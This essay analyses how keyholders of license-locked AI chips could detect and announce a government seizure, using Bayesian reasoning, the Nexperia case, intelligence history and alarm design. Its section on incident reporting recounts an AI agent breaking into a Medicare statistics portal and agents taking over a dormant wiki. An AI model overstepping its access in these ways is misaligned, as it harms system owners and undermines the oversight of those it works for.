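More observers don't necessarily make an announcement more likely. In the volunteer's dilemma, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone benefits if at least one person speaks, but speaking harms the speaker. Suppose the harm is half as large as the benefit, and the observers decide separately. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, two observers both stay silent 25% of the time. With five observers, each speaks only 16% of the time, and all five stay silent 42% of the time. Keyholders can telephone each other, so they should do better. They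 could also make one keyholder responsible for raising the alarm and name a deputy in case that keyholder belongs to the seizing state.

### Weighing the signs together

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence would appear if there had been a seizure, divided by how often it would appear if there had not.

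The earlier example assumed four outages a year at the site and a 1% annual chance of a seizure that silenced it. When the site first goes silent, the odds that the cause is a seizure rather than an outage are therefore 1 to 400. The table adds three signs, using illustrative numbers.

| Evidence | If seized | If an outage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a seizure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
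| The site goes silent | – | – | – | 1 to 400 | 0.25% |
| The silence lasts two days | 100% | 5% | 20 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Power stays at full after every licence lapses | 30% | 1% | 30 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| A credible insider reports a seizure | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 60 to 1 | 98% |

After two days of silence, an outage is still the better guess, but full power and an insider's report make a seizure almost certain.

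The power reading would come only after someone had unlocked the chips. Silence and an insider's report could come while the locks still held, and alone would put the odds of a seizure at 2 to 1, or 67%. Low power would offer little reassurance. In this example, 70% of seized sites and 99% of sites with outages would show it, so it would only reduce the chance of a seizure from 5% to about 3%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent once we know whether there was a seizure. Suppose one outage in 200 is a secret military exercise. The operator disconnects the site, some keyholders quietly issue emergency licences, and an employee who doesn't know about the exercise reports a seizure. If these exercises cause all the mistaken insider reports, each sign can be as reliable as before, with false alarm rates of 1% for power and 0.5% for insiders. But the two false alarms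 now occur together in 0.5% of outages, 100 times as often as if they were independent. The combined likelihood ratio for power and the insider falls from 1,200 to 12, and the chance of a seizure falls from 98% to 38%.

If an exercise might explain an employee's alarm, the most useful next step would be to ask every keyholder whether they had signed emergency licences. A report from a second worried employee would add very little, since the same exercise could have alarmed both.

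People who accept the same evidence may also start with different beliefs. An ally might think a seizure ten times less likely than the example assumes, and a rival might think it ten times more likely. If the signs were independent, the ally would end up 86% confident that a seizure had happened, and the rival 99.8%. If the signs shared a cause, the ally would be 6% confident and the rival 86%, so they could sincerely disagree about whether a seizure had happened.

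### What the government might say

A government that had seized a site could offer several innocent explanations, some of which might be partly true. The evidence in the table is again an extrapolation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Network or power outage | Nearby sites fail too, and repair crews are at work | Separate links fail together while nearby sites work normally |
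| Maintenance | Keyholders had notice, and the chips return on time with intact seals | The work had no notice, or its end date keeps moving |
| Emergency, such as a fire or cyberattack | Outsiders can confirm the damage or threat | Inspectors remain barred after the emergency ends |
| Lawful takeover | The government publishes the order and inspectors stay | Parts of the order are secret, or keyholders may not test the locks |

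A lawful takeover is the hardest explanation to assess, because the government may be telling the truth about the law. Even if a court upheld the seizure, the engineers working on the locks could still be breaking an international agreement. Keyholders should therefore focus on whether the chips still need licences and whether anyone is trying to change that.

They could also ask for something an honest government could easily grant, such as a visit within 48 hours to check seals on randomly chosen chips. Suppose an honest government would refuse 25% of the time, to protect secrets, and a dishonest one would refuse 90% of the time. After two days of silence, a refusal would raise the chance of a seizure from 5% to 15%, while permission would lower it to less than 1%. A dishonest government could still allow the visit and do the work elsewhere, so inspectors should choose which parts of the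 site to see.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia

The case of Nexperia shows how a lawful takeover can stay secret even in a democracy with a free press. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under a 1952 law that no government had used before. The order allowed him to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

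The public learned of the order about 12 days later. Karremans told parliament in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), that he had made no announcement because the matter was commercially sensitive. He published a statement on 12 October only because the order had leaked that day. *Dutch government seizes control over Nexperia amid national security concerns* (Van Gerven, 2025) dates the first newspaper report to a day earlier.

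A separate court case over Nexperia's management was also secret. The judges, who suspended the company's chief executive, barred both sides from discussing the hearing on 1 October. They did not confirm that the hearing had taken place until the newspaper NRC published details, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025).

Some outsiders learned of the order before the public did. Karremans wrote that he had told relevant parties and partners after issuing it. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), China banned the company's Chinese operations from exporting certain products on 4 October. Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025) describes the ban as retaliation. If it was, the Chinese government had learned of the order and responded eight days before the Dutch public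 heard of it.

Nexperia disclosed the Chinese ban on 9 October, according to TrendForce's *Dutch Government Seizes Control of Chinese-Owned Nexperia Over Alleged Technology Leak Risks* (2025). That gave the public an indirect sign too, but customers would have had to guess what had provoked China.

Members of parliament later complained that Karremans should have warned partner countries or the European Commission in advance. According to NL Times, he replied that consulting them was worthwhile only if there was no risk of a leak. A minister planning to seize a data centre would probably reason the same way. The government suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, citing constructive talks with China.

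If a seizure of governed chips also took 12 days to become public, and work on the locks had begun with the order, 78 days of the delay window would remain. But the public would know only about the order and would still have to find out what the engineers were doing. That question didn't arise with Nexperia because there were no locks to break.

### How long AI companies took to report their own incidents

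In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It accessed non-public files, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The public learned of the breach 97 days later, a week after the example's delay window would have closed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed most of the timeline from government emails and text messages.

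| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email to confirmation of the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Confirmation to public announcement | 15 to 23 September | 8 |

OpenAI said it needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed the notification to a public address for security tips. The responsible minister said staff checked that inbox only once a day and it often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned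 of the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Once officials knew, some of them also had reasons to control when the public was told. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister announced the breach five days later. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

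Companies have been similarly reluctant to disclose other incidents. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode did not amount to a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders reported them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

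Under deadlines introduced on 16 September, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases of unexpected model behaviour within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face attack would have had no fixed deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A suspected seizure would be at least as complex, so a similar policy for keyholders would set no fixed deadline for reporting one, even though timing matters most in that case.

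These were embarrassing mistakes by the companies' own software, so they are only a rough guide to how a company would report a government. A company might be quicker to report someone else's wrongdoing, but it might also be under a gag order, which OpenAI was not.

### A false warning and a true one

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited four sources. But most of the detailed reporting came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA did not interview until 2004. American military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator.

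After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, their inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. The agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which made it easier for them to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

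The mistake made later warnings less credible, even when they were true. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, said during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and Parliament voted no. UN inspectors later confirmed that the attackers had used the nerve agent sarin.

Suppose an audience expects an intelligence service to announce 90% of real seizures and to raise a false alarm in 10% of suspicious cases. If the audience initially thinks a seizure is 10% likely, an announcement raises that to 50%. If an earlier mistake has convinced people that the false alarm rate is 30%, the same announcement raises it to only 25%. The service might need weeks of the delay window to gather enough evidence to make up the difference.

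American officials faced this problem before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 3 December 2021, citing officials and an intelligence document with satellite photographs, *The Washington Post* reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Russia denied it. The US government kept releasing details, including an alleged Russian plan to stage a fake attack as a pretext, but often withheld the underlying evidence. In February 2022 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council that he knew people remembered earlier intelligence failures, but that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

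Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, 83 days after the newspaper report. The troops were publicly visible in commercial satellite images, so people mainly disagreed about what Russia intended. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia. Outsiders could disagree in the same way after an open seizure of chips. Everyone would see the soldiers, but some would expect the government to keep its promise to respect the licences.

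The warning didn't prevent the invasion, but it gave allies time to prepare. Within days of the invasion, they had agreed to freeze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. The warning also restored some of the credibility that American intelligence had lost over Iraq. It would be risky to conclude that publishing intelligence early usually works, because if the intelligence had been wrong, publishing it would have repeated the damage of 2003.

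### Logs and automatic alarms

If keyholders published each licence in a tamper-evident log like those for website certificates, anyone could see that a site's renewals had stopped, even if every keyholder stayed silent. Keyholders who had signed licences for a seized site would also have to explain why.

Governments would object to a log that revealed when their military sites were busy. One solution is to publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed entry that nobody can read or later change. The keyholders combine the licence with a secret random number and publish a short fingerprint of the result. In a dispute, they reveal the licence and the number so that anyone can check them against the fingerprint. In the meantime, the log could show how many chips have valid licences across a group of sites. If 20 sites like the example shared one total, it would fall by 5% if every licence at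 one site lapsed, but by only 0.5% if 10,000 chips went missing, which might look like ordinary variation.

Automatic alarms would reduce the need for someone to volunteer. A silent chip can't sign a notice of its own silence, so each keyholder's server would publish a signed notice if heartbeats from a site stopped for an agreed time. Cancelling the notice would take signatures from three of the five keyholders, so the seizing government couldn't suppress it with its own key. The signatures would also help recipients tell a real alarm from a hoax, which was harder with the Australian inbox.

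A rule that is too sensitive would cause frequent false alarms. If the servers at 100 sites like the example published immediately, they would announce about 400 outages a year and one seizure. Waiting two days would reduce the false alarms to about 20 a year, but that would still be enough for journalists to lose interest, and a hostile state could cause more by cutting cables.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. It makes sense to act when the chance of a seizure is above:

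c / (c + b)

Here c is the harm from a false alarm and b is the harm that a true alarm would prevent. If b is 50 times c, the threshold is about 2%. Two days of silence, which give a 5% chance of a seizure, would then justify a public notice. Refusing to renew licences costs more, since 100,000 idle chips would lose $4.8 million a day at the rental price given earlier. If b were only four times c for that step, keyholders should wait until the chance of a seizure reached 20%.

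States should agree these thresholds before anyone knows which site they will apply to. A keyholder deciding during a crisis will face pressure from allies and customers, and a rule agreed in advance lets it say that it had no choice. The public notice should be factual, such as "this site has not reported for 48 hours", and leave accusations for later. A machine can safely send such a notice, but it shouldn't cut off the chips by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, to guard against abuse.

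Analysts from rival states could examine the evidence together. An accusation from a government's rival is weak evidence, because the rival might make it whether or not it was true. If the rival would make the accusation in 90% of real cases and 50% of false alarms, the accusation is only 1.8 times as likely when the alarm is real. If an ally would make it in 30% of real cases and 1% of false alarms, it is 30 times as likely.

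Whether other states believe a finding depends partly on who investigated it. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010, investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden took 55 days to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. China, North Korea's main ally, had no investigators on the team and never endorsed the finding. A joint team for governed chips would need members from the accused state's allies, who might try to delay its report. Each side should therefore be free to publish its own conclusions after a fixed time, perhaps a week.

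### Private notice or public disclosure

Some would argue that telling a few capable governments is enough, because they can impose sanctions, block exports or refuse to renew licences, which the public cannot do. Private notice also protects informants and limits the damage from a false alarm. It lets the accused government stop without humiliation, which may be the quickest way to end a violation. For this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspected breaches of their arms treaties in a confidential commission from 1972. China's response over Nexperia suggests that a government can act within days without waiting for the public.

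The argument for telling the public is strongest when other governments can't or won't act. They may depend on the seizing government for their defence, prefer to trade their silence for a favour, or decide to unlock their own chips in secret. Judges, legislators and voters in the seizing country may be the only people able to stop their government, and they can't respond to a warning that foreign officials keep to themselves. Publicity also makes it harder for governments that already know about the seizure to claim later that they didn't.

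If a country depends on imported chips, privately alerting the exporting state could be enough, because that state would have the motive and the means to respond. For a powerful state using its own chips, foreign pressure may not be enough, so public disclosure seems necessary.

Keyholders could combine the two by giving private notice with a deadline. Security researchers do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing details, but only seven if attackers are already using it. A 90-day deadline would use up the whole delay window in the example, but a seven-day one would give governments time to check the evidence and protect an informant, and the accused state time to admit inspectors. If that state refused, the keyholders would publish what they knew.
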